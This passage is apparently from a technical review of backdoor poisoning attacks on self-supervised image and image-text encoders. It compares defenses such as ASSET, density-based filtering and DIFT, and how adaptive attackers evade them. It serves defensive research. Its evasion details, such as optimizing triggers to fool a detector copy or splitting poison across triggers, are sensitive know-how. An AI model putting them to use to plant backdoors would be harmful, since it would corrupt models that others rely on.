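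Their other tests had mixed results. Narcissus is an attack that adds a faint, optimized pattern to only 25 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images. ASSET found 90.7% of these poisoned images and flagged 1.5% of the clean ones, so the high false-positive rate on clean data can't simply be due to a faulty copy of the code. Against a backdoor that works only on images of one class, ASSET found 73.4% of the poisoned images and flagged 37.5% of the clean ones. For this kind of backdoor, the attacker also adds the trigger to images of other classes and leaves their labels correct. These extra images made up 4% of the dataset, so they can explain only a small part of the false alarms. This backdoor attack depends on labels and has no direct equivalent in self-supervised pretraining.

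Web images are more likely to have the problem of uneven class sizes. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ASSET in labeled training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after shrinking nine of the ten classes and poisoning images from the small classes with BadNets.

| Size of the large class relative to each small class | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
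| 2 times | 88.1% | 38.0% |
| 10 times | 97.5% | 53.1% |
| 100 times | 33.3% | 52.7% |
| 200 times | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to ASSET's reliance on patterns across the whole dataset, which the largest class dominates. The base set adds to the difficulty because it may include few images from the small classes. If one class is 100 times as large as each of nine others, a base set of 1,000 images with the same proportions contains only about nine images of each small class. Clean images from those classes may look as suspicious as poisoned ones. But imbalance cannot account for all the false alarms, because the false alarm rate was already 38% when the large class was only twice the size of the others.

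*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) re-tested ASSET on a self-supervised encoder, trained with SimCLR and backdoored with CTRL, using 5,000 clean images as the base set. When half of the searched images carried the trigger, ASSET flagged 89.6% of those and 30.2% of the clean ones. When only 1% carried the trigger, the rates were apparently 91.0% and 31.1%. (The paper reports these two figures the other way round, but that would contradict its overall score for the detector.) At those rates, in a set of 10,000 images, ASSET would flag 91 with the trigger and about 3,080 without it.

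Hou and colleagues found the nested loops unstable from one epoch to the next and reported the best of ten epochs, which a real defender could not identify without knowing which images are poisoned. They also reported that CTRL's success rate fell only from 95.4% to 49.3%, but they filtered the images for the downstream task and left the backdoored encoder in place. Their result is therefore not comparable with the 2.5% that Pan and colleagues measured after removing the poisoned images and training a new encoder.

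The re-tests roughly match Pan and colleagues' results for how many poisoned images ASSET finds in ordinary attacks, but not for how many clean images it flags. Each re-test used a different set-up, and none repeated the original self-supervised experiment. The low false-positive rates Pan and colleagues reported may therefore be correct for that experiment, but they are a poor guide to what a defender should expect from a new dataset.

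### Does theory guarantee that a detector exists?

Pan and colleagues support their approach with a classic result in statistics, Le Cam's bound. It concerns a detector that has to decide which of two distributions an image came from, here the clean or the poisoned one. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \lVert P_1 - P_2\rVert_{TV}\right)$$

The total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned images ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. Pan and colleagues argue that images with a trigger never occur naturally, so the distance is 1 and a perfect detector exists.

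That is correct if the premise holds, but it has little bearing on ASSET, because the bound describes the best detector for someone who knows both distributions exactly. A defender who uses ASSET has 1,000 clean images and an unlabeled mixture, and must find the detector in a limited number of training steps. Pan and colleagues present ASSET as an attempt to find such a detector and acknowledge they do not know how many images it needs or when its training converges.

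The argument would also apply to harmless differences. If some suspect images carry a photographer's logo that never appears in the base set, a perfect detector for the logo exists too. ASSET cannot distinguish the trigger from such differences, as the test with traffic signs shows.

The bound is also less reassuring for the inner loop, which works with embeddings instead of images. Turning images into embeddings can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it. If the encoder gives some poisoned and clean images the same embedding, no network M can tell them apart, however different the images look. The outer loop can still learn the difference from the images, but only if the inner loop selects enough poisoned ones.

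### Attackers who know about ASSET

Pan and colleagues also tested attackers who try to evade ASSET, but only in labeled training on CIFAR-10. The strongest attacker knows the whole procedure, the network architectures, the suspect data and the base set. This attacker trains a copy of the detector and adjusts each poisoned image over 100 gradient steps so that the copy gives it a low loss. The defender then trains a new detector on the altered images, so the changes have to fool a network the attacker has never seen.

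The table includes BadNets, Blended, Narcissus, WaNet and ISSBA. WaNet slightly warps the image, and ISSBA uses a different faint pattern for each image. In the Label-Consistent attack and Sleeper Agent, the poisoned images have correct labels. All columns except the first describe the adaptive attack.

| Attack | Found, ordinary attack | Found, adaptive attack | Success, no defense | Success after filtering | Success after filtering and unlearning |
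|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 60.6% | 93.1% | 58.3% | 3.2% |
| Blended | 100% | 98.1% | 83.7% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 90.7% | 65.3% | 41.2% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| ISSBA | 95.6% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 22.5% | 0.9% |
| Label-Consistent | 96.2% | 41.4% | 95.6% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.6% | 85.4% | 34.2% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Narcissus | 92.0% | 36.0% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Changing an attack to evade detection often weakened its backdoor. Narcissus, for example, succeeded 99.7% of the time in its ordinary form but only 25.3% after the changes, even without a defense. BadNets kept most of its strength and still succeeded on more than half of the triggered images after filtering.

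Pan and colleagues respond with unlearning, as in ABL. The defender raises the classifier's loss on the flagged images instead of only deleting them. This lowered every success rate to 3.2% or less, even where ASSET had found fewer than half of the poisoned images.

Unlearning depends on a low false-positive rate. Against the adaptive Label-Consistent attack, ASSET also flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and unlearning them reduced clean accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%. At the false-positive rates the other groups measured, a defender would risk losing clean accuracy even without an adaptive attack.

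It is unclear how well unlearning would work in self-supervised pretraining. The version Pan and colleagues tested raises a classification loss, which requires labels. A defender without labels could raise the contrastive loss on the flagged images, but this pushes apart two views of each image that share the trigger and the target-class object, so the encoder might unlearn some of the object along with the trigger.

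Attackers who did not know the defender's network architectures had much less success. When the attacker and defender used different types of network, ASSET found between 83.4% and 100% of the poisoned images, and filtering alone kept every attack's success rate below 9%. However, ASSET also flagged 47.1% of the clean images in the Sleeper Agent test. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret greatly reduces the risk. Secrecy protects the defender only as long as the attacker cannot guess the architecture or devise changes that fool several kinds of network at once.

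## Can poisoned images be isolated by similarity while training continues?

ASSET trains a separate detector to find poisoned images. A simpler approach uses the encoder's own embeddings, where images with a trigger often lie unusually close together. A defender can delete the densest clusters and train a new encoder. A method called DIFT instead removes the poisoned images partway through training, undoes the backdoor and continues training. Against CTRL on CIFAR-10, DIFT cut the attack success rate from about 98% to about 2%, but it needs some labeled clean images. The pattern also reverses in pretraining on pairs of images and captions, where poisoned images lie farther from their neighbors than clean ones do.

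### A dense cluster near a loose one

Li and colleagues noticed the pattern in a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the average distance between image embeddings within each of the ten classes and within an eleventh group, the images carrying the trigger. On a scale where 0 apparently marks the smallest average, the triggered images scored 0.0 and every clean class scored at least 0.56.

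This is consistent with their finding that poisoned images overlap with the target class. The entanglement ratio shows that clean target-class images have many poisoned neighbors, but it doesn't measure how close the poisoned images are to one another. A small, dense cluster of poisoned images inside a looser target-class cluster, or at its edge, would produce both results. The t-SNE maps hide the difference in density because t-SNE adjusts its scale to the local density, which makes dense clusters look larger than they are.

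The dense cluster of triggered images probably sits toward the edge of the target class. Throughout SimCLR training on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the center of the triggered images and the center of the target class, divided by the average similarity among all classes. This ratio was never high for either CTRL or the patch attack. Sun and colleagues attribute this to contrastive training also pushing different images apart, which works against the link between trigger and target class. CTRL succeeded only 32% of the time in their main SimCLR test on CIFAR-10, so the gap may be smaller where the attack works better. The attack can succeed without the cluster reaching the center, because a classifier assigns an image to the target class if that class is the best match.

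Poisoned images do not always form a dense cluster. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) examined encoders trained without labels on data from two attacks designed for labeled training. The poisoned images lay near clean images of their true class instead of clustering together. One of the attacks, BadNets, relies on false labels, so training without labels is unlikely to link its trigger to any one class. A dense cluster is probably a sign that the encoder has learned the trigger. If so, density-based detection fails mainly where the backdoor is weak.

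The decoupling paper builds a defense on this scattering. It trains a classifier on top of the encoder and drops the images that the classifier is least sure about. Li and colleagues tested this filtering step against CTRL and found it ineffective, because the classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones.

### Deleting the densest clusters and retraining

Li and colleagues use their observation to filter the training data. They train an encoder on all the data, embed every image, cluster the embeddings, remove the images in the densest clusters, and train a new encoder on the rest.

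Li and colleagues' main algorithm, DBSCAN, has two settings, a distance ε and a minimum number of images N_min. An image counts as part of a dense region if at least N_min images lie within ε of it, and the algorithm joins neighboring dense regions into one cluster. To choose ε, they computed each image's average distance to its N_min nearest neighbors, sorted these averages, and took the value where the curve bends most sharply, which was 0.3. The table shows the results against CTRL with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The number of missed images follows from the detection rates.

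| Poison rate | N_min | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | about 100 | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% |

Without a defense, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time at a poison rate of 1%. A lenient N_min of 30 removes most of the backdoor but flags about a tenth of the clean images. A strict N_min of 100 flags few clean images but misses enough poisoned ones that the attack still works. A defender cannot tell which setting works better without knowing which images are poisoned.

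The attack can succeed even when the filter misses only a small share of the poisoned images. At a poison rate of 5%, the strict filter found 97.8% of them, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The number of missed images does not fully determine the outcome, because 55 missed images led to a higher success rate than 100 did. In both cases, the missed images made up about 2% of the images left in the target class, so part of the difference may be chance.

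OPTICS, an algorithm that depends less on its settings, found 99.6% of the poisoned images (498 of 500) at a poison rate of 1% and flagged no clean ones. This was far better than either DBSCAN setting, but OPTICS took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN. Li and colleagues left a faster version to future work.

They also combined the filter with channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, which repairs the finished encoder without needing any data. It deletes the parts of the network whose output can change most sharply when the input changes slightly. Pruning the retrained encoder from the second row of the table lowered the attack success rate from 43.8% to 12.6%.

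### How DIFT finds the poisoned images

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, move the search into the training run. DIFT is short for Density-Based Identification and Fine-Tuning. It embeds the training images after each epoch and looks for images in dense regions. For an image with embedding x_i, let d_k(x_i) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. In symbols, this is the smallest radius r that takes in at least k other images:

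$$d_k(x_i) = \min\Big\{\, r : \sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\le r\big]\ge k \Big\}, \qquad \rho_i=\frac{1}{d_k(x_i)}$$

An image's local density ρ_i is high when its k nearest neighbors are close. DIFT takes the images with the highest density as candidates. Comparing all pairs of images would be slow, so the software finds the nearest neighbors with an approximate search.

Some clean images also lie in dense regions, for example near-identical photographs. To sort these out, DIFT uses anchors, which are clean images whose class the defender knows. It needs ten per class. For each candidate, the software computes the average distance to the anchors of every class and keeps the smallest average:

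$$\mathrm{MinDist}(x) = \min_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x-a_{c,j}\rVert$$

Here a_{c,j} is the j-th anchor of class c, and n is 10. A clean image should lie near the anchors of its own class, while a poisoned one should lie at some distance from all anchors because the trigger has pulled it away from ordinary pictures of its class. DIFT fits a mixture of two normal distributions to these distances and treats the group with the larger distances as poisoned. ASSET reports that when poisoned images are rare, such a fit often splits the clean images into two groups instead of separating out the poisoned ones. The fit should work better here because the density ranking has already raised the share of poisoned images among the candidates.

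### The two steps on nine points

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, k is 2, and the training data contains nine images. Three are poisoned pictures of dogs at (3, 4), (3.1, 4) and (3, 4.1). Three are near-identical clean photographs of a cat at (8, 0), (8.2, 0) and (8, 0.2). The last three are ordinary clean pictures of dogs at (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The defender has two anchors per class, at (0, 0) and (3, 0) for dogs and at (8, 1) and (9, 0) for cats.

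The poisoned image at (3, 4) is 0.1 away from both of its nearest neighbors, so its density is 1/0.1, or 10. Its distances to the dog anchors are 5 and 4, which average 4.5. Its distances to the cat anchors average 6.5, so the smaller average is 4.5. The table shows the same calculation for one image from each group.

| Image | Distance to second neighbor | Density | Average distance to dog anchors | Average distance to cat anchors | MinDist |
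|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dog at (3, 4) | 0.10 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Near-identical cat at (8, 0) | 0.20 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary dog at (2, 1) | 1.41 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

If DIFT takes the six densest images as candidates, it selects the three poisoned dogs and the three cats. The cats lie close to the cat anchors, so the anchor step removes them from the candidates. The poisoned images lie far from both sets of anchors, so they remain candidates. They are still closer to the dogs than to the cats, which is why a classifier would label any image with this trigger a dog.

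The anchor step fails if the poisoned images move to the middle of the target class. At (1.5, 0.5), a poisoned image would have a MinDist of 1.6, slightly less than the ordinary dog's 1.8. The anchor step would then classify the three poisoned images as clean, even if they were as close together as before. An attacker who optimizes the trigger to keep it near the target class, as Sun and colleagues do, may therefore be harder to catch than one who uses CTRL.

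In Zhu and colleagues' SimCLR experiment on CIFAR-10, the MinDist values of poisoned and clean candidates were well separated. This supports Sun and colleagues' finding that CTRL's images stay partly apart from the target class, even though the attack was far more successful in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

### From a few certain cases to nearly all of them

DIFT stores the images that look suspicious after one epoch and keeps only those that look suspicious again after the next, repeating this until the set stops changing. This removes false alarms quickly, but it can also drop poisoned images. If a clean image had a 10% chance of looking suspicious in each epoch, independently of the others, it would look suspicious three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. Under the same assumption, a poisoned image with a 95% chance per epoch would survive ten rounds only 60% of the time. In practice,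 neighboring epochs give similar results, so both effects are weaker.

Zhu and colleagues describe detection as happening early in training, but their plot of it covers roughly epochs 100 to 140, so the encoder has had time to learn the trigger. Detection probably depends on this, because the dense cluster appears only once the encoder responds to the trigger.

DIFT uses label spreading to recover poisoned images that the strict steps missed. It gives the remaining suspects the label 1, the anchors −1 and all other images 0. The algorithm then repeatedly passes part of each image's label to its neighbors, with a weight that falls rapidly with distance. With the default settings of scikit-learn, the library Zhu and colleagues used, the weight is 0.82 for two points 0.1 apart and close to zero for two points 1 apart. In the example with nine images, if only the poisoned image at (3, 4) were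 still a suspect after the earlier steps, its label would spread to the other two poisoned images but not to the nearest dog, 2.8 away. DIFT treats all images that end up with the label 1 as poisoned.

On both CIFAR datasets, label spreading raised the share of poisoned images found from low to high. It sometimes also flagged clean images, but few relative to the size of the dataset. Zhu and colleagues report that without label spreading, the attack still succeeded at a high rate. This fits Li and colleagues' experiments, in which small numbers of poisoned images left in the data did damage.

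### Undoing the backdoor without starting over

By the time DIFT has found the poisoned images, the encoder has already learned from them, so dropping them and continuing to train is not enough. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the step that undoes the backdoor, the CTRL attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that the encoder already handles clean images well, so they cause only small updates and the encoder stays close to its backdoored state.

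DIFT therefore fine-tunes the encoder on the n detected images alone, with a loss that pushes their embeddings apart:

$$L_{\mathrm{ft}} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

The square root is almost exactly the distance between two embeddings. The small constant ε keeps the calculation stable when they coincide. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the average distance grows. Without the last term, the encoder could lower the loss without limit by scaling up its embeddings.

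For example, if the embeddings of two detected images lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance R, they are 2R apart and the loss is about −2R + λR². The loss is lowest at R = 1/λ, so with λ at 0.1, the embeddings would settle at a distance of 10 from the origin.

This loss uses neither the trigger nor the target class. It removes the backdoor because the attack works only if the trigger moves different images to the same place. But as with unlearning, the loss may also damage what the encoder has learned about the target class. Later training has to repair any damage with clean images of the class, if any remain.

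MoCo and BYOL need another step because they also train a second network, a slowly updated copy of the one the developer keeps. Fine-tuning does not change this copy, so it still contains the backdoor. With MoCo's default setting, the old weights would still make up half of the copy after about 700 training steps, and the copy's output would meanwhile pull the repaired network back toward its old embeddings. DIFT therefore overwrites the copy with the fine-tuned weights, leaving out BYOL's predictor, which the copy does not have. With MoCo, it also resets the queue, which holds vectors from before the repair.

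Training then continues without the detected images. DIFT resets the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to its initial value and fits the schedule into the remaining epochs. The larger updates at the start should help the encoder move away from its backdoored state.

### Results against CTRL

Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT against CTRL at a 1% poison rate. They compared it with DBSCAN filtering followed by retraining, and with filtering, retraining and pruning together. The table shows attack success rates.

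| Dataset and method | No defense | Filter and retrain | Filter, retrain and prune | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 97.8% | 51.9% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 27.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 95.9% | 65.6% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 96.0% | 63.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
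| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 27.7% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 3.6% |

DIFT had the lowest attack success rate in every row and lost little clean accuracy on the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the remaining 1.5% to 2.5% is probably close to what a clean encoder would show. Zhu and colleagues apparently count only test images from other classes, since otherwise even a clean encoder would score nearly 10%. On ImageNet-100, 3.6% to 5.3% is several times the chance rate of 1%, so some of the backdoor survives. Zhu and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off.

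DIFT's advantage over plain filtering is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The 47.4% for filtering and retraining is close to the 43.8% that Li and colleagues measured with an N_min of 100, their example of a badly chosen setting. With an N_min of 30, they reached 13.3%. The 13.1% for the combined defense is also close to their 12.6%, which started from the same bad setting. OPTICS missed only two poisoned images, so retraining after an OPTICS filter might come close to DIFT, but Li and colleagues give no attack success rate for it. DIFT's clearer advantage is that it avoids training a second encoder from scratch.

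The strength of the trigger may also have made detection easier. In the original CTRL experiments, Li and colleagues used a trigger strength of 50 in the training images and 100 at test time. Zhu and colleagues report only one strength, 100. Without a defense, the attack succeeds much more often in their experiments than in the original ones, for instance 98.4% instead of 61.9% of the time with BYOL on CIFAR-10. A stronger trigger probably also produces a denser cluster of poisoned images farther from the anchors. A harder test would use a weak trigger in the training data and a strong one at test time, which CTRL allows.

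Zhu and colleagues report that DIFT also works against the patch attack and CorruptEncoder. The patch result may be weak evidence, because they describe a patch in a fixed position, and that attack failed in the original CTRL experiments even without a defense.

### Did the defense remove the backdoor or the class?

The near-zero rates on CIFAR-100 may come from removing the target class rather than from how well DIFT repairs an encoder. At a poison rate of 1%, the attacker alters nearly every target-class image in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, so a filter that finds all the poisoned images deletes nearly the whole class.

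The encoder then trains on no pictures of that class for the rest of the training, and fine-tuning has just spread apart the embeddings of those it trained on before. A classifier built on this encoder may recognize the class poorly and so seldom assign any image to it, with or without the trigger. This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy on the target class alone. Overall clean accuracy could not reveal the problem, because losing one class in a hundred lowers it by at most one percentage point.

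The results for plain filtering fit this explanation. If nearly all target-class images carry the trigger, the ones a filter misses are the only examples of the class left, and each links the class to the trigger. That may be why filtering and retraining left an attack success rate of 63% to 75% on CIFAR-100 but only about 50% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-100 results fit less well, because deleting the class did not reduce DIFT's rates to zero.

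The CIFAR-10 results are therefore the best evidence for DIFT, because 4,500 clean images of the target class remain, so a low attack success rate cannot come from a missing class. A test on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 0.5% or less, with accuracy measured separately for the target class, would show whether a missing class explains the low success rates on datasets with more classes.

### What the anchors require

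Ten anchors per class amount to 100 images on CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the training data. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is far less than the 5% of clean data that earlier defenses commonly use. The reduction is smaller on CIFAR-100, where ten per class amount to 1,000 images, or 2%. The anchors also need class labels, unlike the 1,000 clean images in ASSET's base set.

A defender who pretrains on web images may not even have a list of classes. DIFT might not need labels if it averaged the distance to the ten nearest anchors instead of the ten anchors of one class, but the anchors would still have to cover everything in the dataset. Otherwise, DIFT would flag near-identical copies of a clean picture that resembles none of the anchors, because it identifies poison as images that are densely clustered and far from every anchor.

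It is also unclear where the anchors for the target class would come from on the datasets with 100 classes. Zhu and colleagues assume that the training data includes a small clean part, but if the attacker has altered every picture of a class, the defender would need another source of anchors.

### What the theorem bounds

Zhu and colleagues argue that the dense cluster is an inherent result of backdoor training and support this with a theorem. It assumes that the distance between any two images is at most D, and that the loss and its gradient change only gradually, at rates limited by the constants L and s. It also assumes that adding the trigger brings any two images closer together by a factor of at least C. For a poison rate γ, a batch size B and K training steps, their proof arrives at the bound

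$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f(z)-f(z')\rVert \le \frac{2L(K-1)}{B}\left[(K-2)\left(s+\frac{\big(C+(1-C)\gamma^2\big)D}{BC}\right)+L\right]$$

They conclude that the embeddings of any two inputs become nearly identical if the poison rate and C are large enough.

The bound hardly depends on the poisoning, however. Only the fraction with D contains γ and C, and it can be rewritten as

$$\frac{D}{B}\left(1-\gamma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\right)$$

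At a poison rate of 1%, γ² is 0.0001, so even an infinitely strong trigger would lower this part of the bound by only 0.01%. The whole bound also grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so after a realistic training run it allows very large distances.

The effect disappears for CTRL, which adds almost the same pattern to every image. Adding the same pattern to two images does not change the distance between them, so C is 1 and γ drops out of the formula.

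The theorem also applies to any two inputs, so it cannot explain why poisoned images are closer together than clean ones. Zhu and colleagues address this with another proposition, which assumes that the trigger also brings images closer together in the embedding space. That is nearly the same as assuming that poisoned images form a dense cluster. The support for density-based detection therefore comes from the measurements.

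### Why poisoned images look sparse in image-text training

The opposite pattern appears in CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoned images have much sparser neighborhoods than clean ones in CLIP encoders. They flag images with a large distance to the k-th nearest neighbor, while DIFT looks for images with a small one.

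The method works well on CLIP. With a patch trigger, a poison rate of 0.01% and a ResNet-50 image encoder, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a larger distance than a randomly chosen clean one in 99.75% of comparisons. This percentage is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%. Huang and colleagues also removed the 10% of images rated most isolated by a refined version of this score, then trained again. Seven of nine attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the other two succeeded 9.6% and 15.0% of the time.

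The reversal comes partly from how the two methods search for neighbors. DIFT searches the whole dataset, while Huang and colleagues search random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs with k set to 16. At a poison rate of 0.01%, most batches contain no poisoned image and few contain more than one. The sixteenth neighbor of a poisoned image is then almost certainly clean, and it is far away if poisoned images form a tight cluster far from clean data, as Huang and colleagues describe.

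The example with nine points shows the same effect. If the sample contains only one of the three poisoned images, that image's second-nearest neighbor is 3.2 away instead of 0.1. The image changes from the densest to the most isolated, although no embedding has moved. Huang and colleagues observed something similar when they raised the number of poisoned images in a batch of about 1,000 from one to 128. The typical neighbor distance dropped sharply for poisoned images but hardly changed for clean ones.

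But sampling cannot fully explain these results. At a poison rate of 5%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 poisoned images, so all 16 of a poisoned image's nearest neighbors could also be poisoned. If the poisoned images formed a cluster as dense as CTRL's, their neighbor distances would be smaller than those of clean images and the AUC would fall toward zero. Instead, the AUC was 100%, and it was 95.4% at a poison rate of 10%. In CLIP, poisoned images therefore seem to be farther from one another than clean images are from their neighbors.

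Differences in the data could be responsible. In most of the CLIP attacks, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of many things and gives them captions that name the target in different ways. CTRL's poisoned images all show the same class, and training compares them only with other images. Huang and colleagues' search also includes caption embeddings as possible neighbors, which may affect the distances for clean and poisoned images differently.

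The closest CLIP counterpart to CTRL is an attack that puts the patch only on images whose captions already mention the target. Its poisoned images still looked isolated, with an AUC of 96.8%. But at its poison rate of 0.07%, a batch contains only one or two poisoned images, so the sampling effect alone could explain this result.

For another density measure, the difference between poisoned and clean images did reverse as the poison rate rose. Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. Poisoned images had higher values than clean ones in 99.3% of comparisons at a poison rate of 0.01%, but in only 0.3% at a rate of 1%. A detector that flags high values would therefore work only at the lower rate.

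A defender therefore has to consider the training method, the number of poisoned images and the size of the sample before assuming that poisoned images are dense or sparse. DIFT has a similar limit at very low poison rates, even though it searches the whole dataset. If fewer than k + 1 poisoned images share a trigger, the k-th neighbor of each has to be clean, and the cluster no longer looks dense. An attacker could try to exploit this by spreading the poisoned images over several triggers, but the encoder would then have fewer images from which to learn each trigger.

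## Do the training objective and schedule limit the damage?

A defender can also leave the poisoned images in the data and change what the encoder learns from them. Objectives that do not align two views of an image resist a single-patch trigger much better than MoCo or BYOL. Masked autoencoders (MAE), the most accurate of these objectives, lose that advantage against a frequency trigger on ImageNet-100 and against several patches per image. Early stopping, bagging and removing random crops all weakened the PoisonedEncoder attack but also made the encoder much less accurate.

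### One patch, five objectives

Saha and colleagues ran their patch attack on three methods that align views (MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF) and two older ones that do not (Jigsaw and RotNet). MSF pulls a view toward both its partner and the partner's nearest neighbors. Jigsaw trains the network to work out the arrangement of shuffled image pieces, and RotNet trains it to tell how far an image has been rotated.

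The table shows the number of false positives on triggered test images, averaged over ten target classes. The downstream classifier was trained on either 1% or 10% of the labels.

| Method | Clean encoder, 1% of labels | Poisoned encoder, 1% of labels | Clean encoder, 10% of labels | Poisoned encoder, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 19 | 606 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 17 | 1,872 |
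| MSF | 13 | 830 | 14 | 1,491 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 48 | 46 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 35 | 32 |

The attack had almost no effect on Jigsaw and RotNet. With the other three methods, it grew stronger when the classifier was trained with more clean labels.

Saha and colleagues attribute the difference to view alignment, which rewards detecting the trigger. Solving a jigsaw puzzle does not, because a trigger patch at a random position provides little information about where a piece belongs. In RotNet, the patch's irregular color pattern shows how the image was rotated, so learning the patch helps the network predict the rotation, but nothing in the task ties the patch to the target class.

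The accuracy figures fit this account. Classifiers trained with 10% of the labels got 34.6% of triggered images right on clean RotNet encoders, but only 26.6% on poisoned ones. The poisoned encoders had apparently learned to respond to the trigger, but the extra errors were not misclassifications into the target class. With Jigsaw, the two accuracies were nearly equal.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of aligning views. The Jigsaw and RotNet encoders were so weak that classifiers trained on 1% of the labels recognized only about 20% of clean images, and an encoder that barely recognizes the target class can hardly link a trigger to it. Tejankar and colleagues tested a BYOL encoder after 20 of 200 epochs, when its clean accuracy was 27%, and found only 73 false positives for the Rottweiler class. Saha and colleagues also took the Jigsaw and RotNet features from earlier layers,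 where Li and colleagues found CTRL to be weaker.

### Are masked autoencoders safer?

MAE, which reconstructs a hidden 75% of each image instead of aligning views, is a better test because its encoders are accurate.

Saha and colleagues found that the patch attack raised MAE's false positives only from 13 to 82. But they fine-tuned the whole MAE network on labeled images, while for the other methods they trained a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may explain the low count.

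Tejankar and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone cut false positives with MoCo-v3 from 1,709 to 686. That is still seven times the 98 they counted with a fine-tuned MAE encoder of the same architecture. The real gap may be smaller, because they fine-tuned MAE for 90 epochs and MoCo-v3 for 30, and averaged the MAE result over four target classes instead of ten.

Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping every encoder frozen. The table shows their results without a defense, with false positives for the two patches and success rates for CTRL. The last column gives results for an MAE encoder trained on clean data.

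| Dataset and trigger | SimCLR | MoCo v3 | BYOL | MAE | MAE, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 404 | 411 | 455 | 83 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, colored square | 435 | 374 | 446 | 104 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 61.4% | 56.3% | 39.7% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100, checkerboard | 168 | 67 | 290 | 28 | 5 |
| ImageNet-100, colored square | 141 | 119 | 263 | 68 | 5 |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 25.0% | 23.6% | 40.9% | 30.7% | 0.3% |

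(For CTRL with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the paper's other figure, 81.4%, is more likely to be right.)

MAE had the fewest false positives with both patches on both datasets, which supports the idea that aligning views makes patch attacks stronger. But on ImageNet-100, the colored square still caused about 14 times as many false positives with MAE as with a clean encoder.

The results differ for the CTRL attack. MAE was by far the least vulnerable method on CIFAR-10, but more vulnerable than SimCLR and MoCo v3 on ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 comparison is more reliable because all four methods trained the same type of vision transformer. For CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues name only a convolutional network, which does not suit MAE's masking, so MAE may have used a different network.

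Reconstruction can also reward learning a trigger if the trigger helps predict the hidden part of the image. CTRL's wave runs through the whole picture, so the visible part shows how the wave continues in the hidden part. A single patch helps predict only the small area it covers. This would explain why MAE resists patches better than it resists CTRL on ImageNet-100, but not why the CTRL rate is low on CIFAR-10.

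### Several patches per image

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, strengthened the patch attack against MAE by pasting the same patch nine times. They pretrained on 20 ImageNet classes and poisoned 4.5% of the images, or about 90% of the target class if the classes are equally large.

With STL10 as the downstream dataset, one patch gave a success rate of 28.9%, compared with 15.1% for a clean encoder. Nine patches gave 97.7%, compared with 17.5% for a clean encoder. When the downstream task was the 20 ImageNet classes themselves, the success rate rose from 21.4% with one patch to 61.0% with nine. The 98.9% on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of the attack's effect, because with a clean encoder the classifier already assigned 57% of the images with nine patches to the target class.

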